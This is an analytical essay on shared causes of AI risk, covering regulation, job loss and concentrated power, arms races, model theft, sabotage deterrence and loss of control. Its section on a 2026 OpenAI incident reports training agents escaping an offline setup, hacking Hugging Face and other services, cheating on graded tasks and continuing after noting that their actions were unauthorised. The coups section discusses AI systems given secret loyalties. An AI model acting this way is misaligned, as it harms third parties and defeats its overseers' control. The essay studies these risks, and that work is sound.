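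China has binding rules too. *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* (李, 2026) reports that 1,112 generative AI services had completed an official filing procedure by the end of August 2026. The authorities have also run campaigns against providers that failed to file. The number of filings is good evidence of administrative capacity, but we can't tell from it how closely officials examined any of the services or what they looked for.

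The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary but has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are set. A company that hires its own auditor also has some choice over who judges it, although Anthropic and OpenAI have separately agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

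The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. But it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

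Governments also have no single obvious place to agree on something stronger. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Earlier that month, the UN had held its first global dialogue on governing AI in Geneva.

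This patchwork could be an early stage of a fuller system. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with narrow, practical measures and built on them. Shared alerts about AI incidents could be a similar start. But a system that takes decades to build may come too late for a technology that changes every few months.

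### Is institutional weakness a cause or a result?

Institutional weakness deserves its own place among the common causes because it isn't only a result of fast capability growth. The 24 countries face much the same models improving at the same pace, yet their readiness differs widely. High-income countries are better prepared overall, but the World Internet Conference finds that income doesn't fully explain the differences. Even countries with similar overall readiness differ in safety research, independent verification and other abilities. Other factors, such as what governments choose to pay for, must account for these differences.

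Lobbying is another possible explanation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires developers to publish and report information. The companies' opposition may well have been decisive, but Newsom also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now makes a similar point about rules that depend on computing power alone.

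Some governments hold back from regulating AI without much persuasion from companies. Chatham House notes that Britain explicitly puts innovation ahead of regulation to keep its position in a changing world economy. Competition between states therefore helps to produce weak institutions, and the two shouldn't be treated as wholly separate causes. Rapid progress, the capability-control gap and weak institutions also overlap, because the gap already includes what governments can do. Treating them as three independent causes would count some of the same problem twice.

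Even so, institutional lag can be partly a result of other causes and still make matters worse. Suppose that under heavy competitive pressure, ten of every hundred models that developers finish are dangerous, and a good regulator stops eight of the ten. Without the regulator, the number that reach the public rises from two to ten. If competition were mild and only one model in every hundred were dangerous, losing the same regulator would raise the number from 0.2 to one. The harm a weak regulator allows therefore depends on how many dangerous models developers produce. But a government can strengthen its regulator without waiting for AI to slow down or for companies to stop competing.

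## Can job loss lead to concentrated power?

Courts and elections restrain a ruler only while enough people insist that the ruler obey them. People can insist partly because the ruler needs them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and they can refuse. Several writers fear that AI will end this need, and that job loss will therefore lead to concentrated power.

The argument has four steps:

1. States and companies need people's work, taxes and military service, and this need gives people political weight.
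2. AI comes to supply most of what people now supply.
3. People can no longer win concessions by threatening to withhold it.
4. Whoever owns or commands the AI faces fewer checks.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI can lose leverage over their government even if it replaces their income. Suppose a government collects $600 billion a year in taxes, all from activity that needs workers. A month-long general strike would cost it $50 billion. If AI did 90% of the work and the government still collected $600 billion by taxing the profits, the same strike would cost it only $5 billion. Workers would then have a tenth of their former leverage, even if the government paid those who lost their jobs a generous income.

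### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

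As AI takes over, each system can drift away from what people want, and that drift can spread to the others. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for laws that favour more automation, then pay for advertising that makes it seem normal. Nobody has to plan this or end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to AI systems, so their worst case is as much a gradual loss of control as a concentration of power.

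Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) borrows from the "resource curse", the theory that oil-rich states neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil and not from taxing people's work. Drago thinks AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few will control it. A government funded by AI profits gains little by educating workers. The series predicts that companies will first stop hiring juniors and then lay off increasingly senior staff. An earlier essay that informed the series, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that such AI would entrench those who already hold power. Today a talented engineer with no money can threaten a rich company, but this will be harder once the company can buy unlimited talent.

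The last version is a deliberate seizure of power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that others rely on, or a few officials could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The people most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and the danger extends to established democracies.

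| | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *The Intelligence Curse* | *AI-enabled coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Economy, culture and state stop needing people | Investing in people stops paying | Leaders stop needing people who can refuse |
| Who gains | Perhaps AI systems, perhaps nobody in particular | Owners of AI and governments that live on its profits | One person or a small group |
| Does anyone have to intend it? | No | No | Yes |
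| Does it take mass job loss? | Yes | Yes | No |

The risk of a coup depends much more on which jobs AI takes than on how many. A country with 50 million workers might have 300,000 soldiers and police officers, so replacing all of them would remove only 0.6% of its jobs. But if every accountant and translator lost their work while the army stayed human, a coup would be no easier than before.

### Do people owe their rights to being useful?

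The Industrial Revolution let democracies flourish because nations needed educated, informed and empowered citizens to stay competitive, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Kulveit and colleagues give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education, and democracy followed two generations later.

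But rulers who need workers don't always give them rights. The Black Death killed much of Europe's population and made labour scarce everywhere. Serfdom declined in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour gives landowners a reason to enslave people as well as to pay them more, and that their choice depends on politics.

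The history of schools is also more complicated than the argument suggests. Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, found in 2022 that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. She argues that they wanted obedient citizens more than skilled ones. Her account still supports a version of the first step, because a government that fears revolt has to take some notice of its people. Cheap AI surveillance could weaken that reason too.

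Political scientists have tested the resource curse, with conflicting results. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. Because oil states may differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods. They reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make these countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had run and kept far more of the profit.

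If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. Private companies own nearly all frontier AI, so a government that wants those profits has to tax or seize them. Until it does, it may depend on AI companies much as it used to depend on taxpayers, which would give the companies the leverage that workers had lost.

AI profits also depend more on domestic spending than oil profits do. An oil state can sell its oil abroad, while an AI company sells much of its product to businesses that need customers at home. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is also stronger than the evidence that it brings down democracies. Countries that were already democratic have coped well with oil. Norway, for example, found it in 1969 and remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

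The first step therefore has empirical support, but the data are mixed and come from states that still needed many of their people, since even the richest oil monarchy employs human guards.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

Researchers can follow the second step almost month by month. The best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025, updated August 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

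They find no widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has grown by about 10% in the three less exposed groups and fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed. Their employment in the most exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

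The decline came from fewer hires, not more departures. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. There are three main reasons for doubt:

- Exposed jobs tend to need degrees. In the main regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect.
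- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so some of the fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 points took it below where it had been before the pandemic.
- National survey data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

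Government records partly support the theory that AI reduced young workers' employment. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries instead of occupations and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate changes. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, which slightly weakens the case that AI was responsible, because few employers could have reorganised their work within weeks. However, they may have paused hiring because they expected to need fewer people.

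*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, gave each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates used to take. It reports that initial employment for new graduates of the most exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). It examines unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, because new graduates look for work in summer and AI had by then become common in workplaces. Unemployment in this group didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but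 weren't actively searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

These findings can partly be reconciled if some graduates are taking jobs outside their field. A computer science graduate who works in a café isn't unemployed, even though a software company has hired one fewer programmer. Lower earnings among graduates of exposed majors fit this explanation. The 5-point fall in employment fits it less well, but Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover graduates of all subjects, so lower employment in a few subjects would be hard to see.

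Layoffs are equally hard to find in the totals. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI, though claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims reveal little about graduates who were never hired, since people usually need a work history to qualify. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

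Slower wage growth might also be a sign that workers are losing bargaining power. Edlich and Slok (2026) studied 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo. They found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in the occupations where people use AI most, with the lowest-paid workers losing the most, but found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the reverse, a large effect on young people's employment and little on base pay. Until researchers explain the difference, neither result is firm evidence that AI has reduced workers' bargaining power.

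Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and expects companies to wait for a recession before making most of the cuts, as they have with earlier kinds of automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do wait, job figures from years of growth will understate AI's effect on employment.

Even one in 11 is far from most of the workforce. The shortage of junior jobs matches the first stage that *The Intelligence Curse* predicts, but we would see much the same shortage if AI were only changing how people start their careers. In the later stages, experienced workers would lose jobs, and after three and a half years the payroll data show no such pattern.

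### Could people keep their power without their jobs?

No country has reached the third or fourth step, so what anyone writes about them is conjecture, including the replies.

Optimists reply that new jobs will replace the old ones, as they have after earlier waves of automation. Employers have attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these cuts with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. This comparison makes AI's effect on employment look better than it is, because it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, and because the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a more encouraging survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% said they had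 lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI may take over that work too. In their simple illustrative model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not be evidence against their theory, which makes it hard to test in time. They suggest watching other signs, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

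Redistribution would protect people's incomes, and a government could pay for it with taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who live on state payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Alaska is a small example of this risk. Its oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, which the governor cut roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But Alaska has also lived largely on oil money for decades and still holds free elections. This is some evidence against the gloomier forecasts, although Alaska is part of a larger democracy and so has protections that an independent oil state would lack.

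Giving people shares in AI companies, or in a fund that politicians can't easily interfere with, would make them less dependent on each year's budget, though they would still depend on courts to protect their shares.

The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If AI put most adults out of work, they would be a majority with a strong common interest. This is a good reason to doubt that job loss would quickly make voters powerless. But pensioners have always lived among workers whom the state did need, many of them their own children, so their example doesn't show how a government would treat its citizens if it needed hardly any of them.

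Votes also need people to enforce them, and this part of the argument relies most on *AI-enabled coups*. If a president lost an election and ordered the army to stay in the capital, the outcome would depend on whether the army obeyed. Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, but still one worth having. In Beijing in 1989, one Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders carried out the order. Davidson and colleagues propose partial substitutes for this safeguard, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent providers.

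How well these replies work may depend on timing. While employers still need many workers, people who see jobs disappearing can strike, vote and demand new laws. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Angry voters could interrupt it, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries and companies to stop them. The danger would then be greatest where job loss is too slow to cause alarm but steady enough to erode people's leverage.

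### When owners choose what to automate

Power can also shape job loss. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described how American manufacturers automated machine tools after the Second World War. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. Another, numerical control, let engineers write the instructions in an office. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force, which paid for much of the research, preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. Other historians put more weight on its technical advantages, such as its ability to make complex aircraft parts.

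Companies that own AI can choose whether to sell systems that help workers or replace them. For example, a company can sell a hospital a system that helps nurses notice early signs of infection, or one that lets the hospital employ fewer nurses. This choice seems to matter, since the payroll data show that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people. But nobody has shown that companies with more market power choose replacement more often. If they did, job loss and power concentration could reinforce each other, because companies could spend profits from automation on lobbying that makes further automation easier.

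Concentrated ownership could even slow job loss, since the monopolist in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automates less than competing firms do. The monopolist holds back only as long as it needs ordinary people as customers. If it sold mainly to other automated companies, it would not have this reason to keep workers.

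## How do arms races, security failures and loss of control bring one another on?

Arms races, security failures and loss of control could bring one another on within weeks, whereas job loss, if it leads to concentrated power, will probably take years to do so. Rival states may deploy AI before testing it properly. Theft may wipe out a careful developer's lead. An AI system that escapes control may break into other people's computers, and a government that fears a rival's breakthrough may turn to sabotage or war.

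### Rushing systems into service

In October 1960, Soviet engineers found a fault in a new long-range missile, the R-16, shortly before its first test flight. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin had them repair it on the launch pad with its tanks full, because draining them would have delayed the launch. An engine fired, killing Nedelin and dozens of others. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with the United States in long-range missiles, though Nedelin also wanted to launch before the November anniversary of the revolution.

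A government might deliberately accept a similar danger from AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that thinks the resulting Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control will build the system, accepting a 10% chance of disaster for everyone to avoid a 20% chance of disaster for itself.

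Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about nuclear weapons. As warfare speeds up, leaders have less time to decide, and some may let AI decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Several governments have given assurances that they won't hand such decisions to AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to that, especially a weaker one that was losing ground.

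It is less certain that states in a race test less. Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since a drone swarm that picks the wrong target may attack its own side. Lawfare also points out that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. A state that expects to compete for decades gains less by skipping three months of tests than one that expects a single winner next year. The case for this link rests on incentives and historical parallels. It would be much stronger if a study had found that states test military AI less thoroughly when they feel a rival close behind.

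### Smaller wars

Research on AI and war mostly concerns the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) test the assumption that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts matter much less as a source of catastrophic risk. They find it poorly supported in two respects. Smaller wars can draw in great powers on opposite sides, and they can spread skills that terrorists could use. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and people linked to cartels have since reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones. This example involves human skill, though, and Kempkey and colleagues don't claim that knowledge of AI has spread the same way yet.

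They also ask whether smaller wars raise the expected harm from loss of control, which they call the most speculative part of their study. Suppose a government in a long civil war has lost half its staff officers. It might rush to replace them with AI agents, and let the agents move ammunition and choose targets without human approval. If the agents then began to misbehave, outside experts might not hear about it, or might be unable to reach the data centre safely.

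The same government might instead become more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon is most dangerous in the middle of a battle. It would also need access to very advanced AI. Kempkey and colleagues therefore give no numerical estimates for this part and recommend more research. They find that a few conditions, such as shorter decision times and the spread of AI capabilities, recur in several of the routes they study. These may be common causes, though they warn that such conditions are easy to count twice.

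### Stolen and copied models

A developer with a long lead has time to test carefully. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six months of that year on testing. If a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and gives them to the rival, the company immediately loses its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader takes fewer safety precautions as its lead shrinks. The thief can also retrain the stolen copy to remove its safeguards, so the company's project and the rival's may both soon be dangerous.

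Katzke and Futerman doubt that any security could reliably stop a determined state, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Strict security also has drawbacks, including secrecy. Close surveillance may drive away good researchers, and putting the whole project in one place makes it easier to attack.

A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, though more slowly, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese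 officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique.

Nobody has established how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Both sides have a motive, since the first account makes American export controls on chips look more successful and the second gives Chinese engineers more credit. One test would be for American companies to withhold their best models for a year. If the gap then widened sharply, distillation was probably the main reason it had narrowed.

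Even if distillation shortens the lead, the leaders may not become less careful. Four days after the accusation, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, arguing that the United States could keep its lead if the slowdown were coordinated. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of the month. Neither company visibly rushed in response, though these two cases don't prove that a shrinking lead has no effect. A developer might even have less reason to hurry if it expects rivals to copy whatever it builds. Nobody can distill a model that its developer keeps private, so the threat of copying also gives companies a reason to delay releases, although they may keep building better models in the meantime.

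### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the clearest case of a misbehaving system that was also a security threat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June. OpenAI meant many of the agents to work alone and offline, but these agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, and then found a way to reach the internet through it.

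An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the store on July 4, the managers who handled the outage didn't realise that agents had been using it to communicate. The security team closed a weakness it knew about and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the notes. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

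The test required agents to break into software, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents looked for answers on other companies' computers. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but carried on. The attack on Hugging Face peaked from July 11 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

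The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material to a public page. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had gained access to four other public services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but after reading about the test online they expected the grader to check their methods too, which OpenAI's version did not do.

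Security and control failed together here. The agents broke in while pursuing a high score, and weak security made the break-in possible. OpenAI first treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, so it fixed one vulnerability but not the behaviour that had led the agents to find it. OpenAI traced the problem to the agents only after an alarm on July 19. It then quarantined the main model, delayed its largest training runs and began to monitor its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely.

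METR has documented dozens of other incidents, at all the major AI companies, in which agents violated their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An OpenAI agent had also breached Australia's Medicare portal the month before this event. The evidence that misbehaving systems cause security incidents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that arms races shorten testing.

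The incident provides less evidence about whether people could lose control permanently. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing, and they had been running with reduced safeguards on a test that rewarded hacking. Amodei fears a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable than these agents.

Such an accident could also worsen an arms race. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part five days later. If the agents had broken into a foreign army's network instead, its generals might have spent those five days not knowing who was responsible, and they would probably have suspected a deliberate attack.

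### Fear of a rival's breakthrough

States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could tempt them to do so again. Spies can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. China and the United States might fight over Taiwan even without AI, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

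*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares this danger with a nuclear standoff, using a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from attacking itself. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile once victory is worth about 12, but at a 10% chance victory has to be worth 910. Submarines that can survive a first strike keep π low, so each side can wait safely.

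The paper argues that waiting offers no such safety in a race to AGI. If the leader succeeds, it can dominate the state that waited, which then cannot retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, both states suffer. This comparison assumes that the first state to build AGI wins everything, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Still, Rendall and colleagues don't think China is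 currently bent on racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that if everyone expected this, nobody would try to build a superintelligence alone.

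Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it was finished, so it could work even if nobody could prove who was responsible for the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no people involved. They want governments to discuss such limits in advance, warn each other before escalating and eventually allow inspections. They also advise against heavily fortifying data centres, because a rival might take that as preparation for a bid to dominate.

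Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so a determined government would rather continue a project with, say, a 30% chance of surviving sabotage than stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to delay a determined rival, but they largely concede that the threat might not stop one.

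David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will be left, and a small dispute could become very dangerous.

Mistakes are probably the most serious problem. Rehman and his colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government is more likely to act on a mistake if it has already prepared its attacks and announced its right to use them. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less. A government might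 also take an accident in its own data centre for sabotage and retaliate.

Other analysts at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would undermine MAIM, which works only while data centres remain vulnerable.

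### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to build superintelligence should reject the race. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, a race brings three dangers.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack while it still can. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. A state could try to hide its project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. The rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety work. Spying makes the problem worse, because a lead is worth little if the rival can steal the work, and a rival that can't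 steal it has more reason to bomb the data centres.

An arms race could also lead to loss of control. An AI would gain a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave its developers little time to learn to control it. Even a state that won and kept control would have given a few of its officials or executives power that nobody at home could resist, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

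Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with payoffs like these, with country A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still give A enough confidence to hold back. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, A would need to be more than 50% confident that B will hold back.

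The argument depends on leaders sharing this view of the payoffs. A president who believed that American engineers could control a superintelligence might value winning alone at 12, and would then race regardless of what China did. Katzke and Futerman show that such a president would be ignoring dangers implied by their own premises, but governments can act on inconsistent beliefs for a long time.

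Inspections may also become harder. Katzke and Futerman expect them to work partly because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms could reduce that need. This problem is more pressing than it looked in 2024, because Kaplan found that better methods have driven most recent progress at Anthropic.

### Could an incident bring rivals together?

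A frightening event can also make enemies cooperate. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

The Hugging Face incident had some of this effect on companies. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and said every frontier company should act as though it had happened to them. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators and then agree on common limits within democratic countries, after which governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since let evaluators in.

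Governments have done less. The US agencies made their accusation about distillation less than two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call in November.

The events of 2026 therefore support the hopeful view for companies much more than for states. One likely reason is that the break-in threatened no government. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders in Washington and Moscow, and both sides knew who had put the missiles in Cuba. An AI incident large enough to frighten Washington and Beijing might push them towards an agreement, but only if each believed the other hadn't caused it on purpose.

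## Is it a mistake to explain the five risks by common causes?

Rapid progress, competition and weak institutions each contribute to several of the five risks, but critics with very different views doubt that these shared causes are the best explanation. Some think a single cause matters far more than the rest. Others think the risks arise in too many different ways to share an explanation, or that causes this broad could explain almost anything.

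### Would removing the other causes only delay disaster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, threatening human survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its rules line by line, so they can't be sure what it will end up pursuing. If nobody can align a superhuman system, a careful company would kill everyone, as a reckless one would. Milder competition and better regulators would then change only when this happened.

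But the date matters if researchers can use the extra time. Suppose they have a 4% chance each year of solving alignment. If companies build a superintelligence in three years, the chance of a solution in time is about 12%. If they take 15 years, it is about 46%. The delay would be worthless only if nobody could ever solve the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that.

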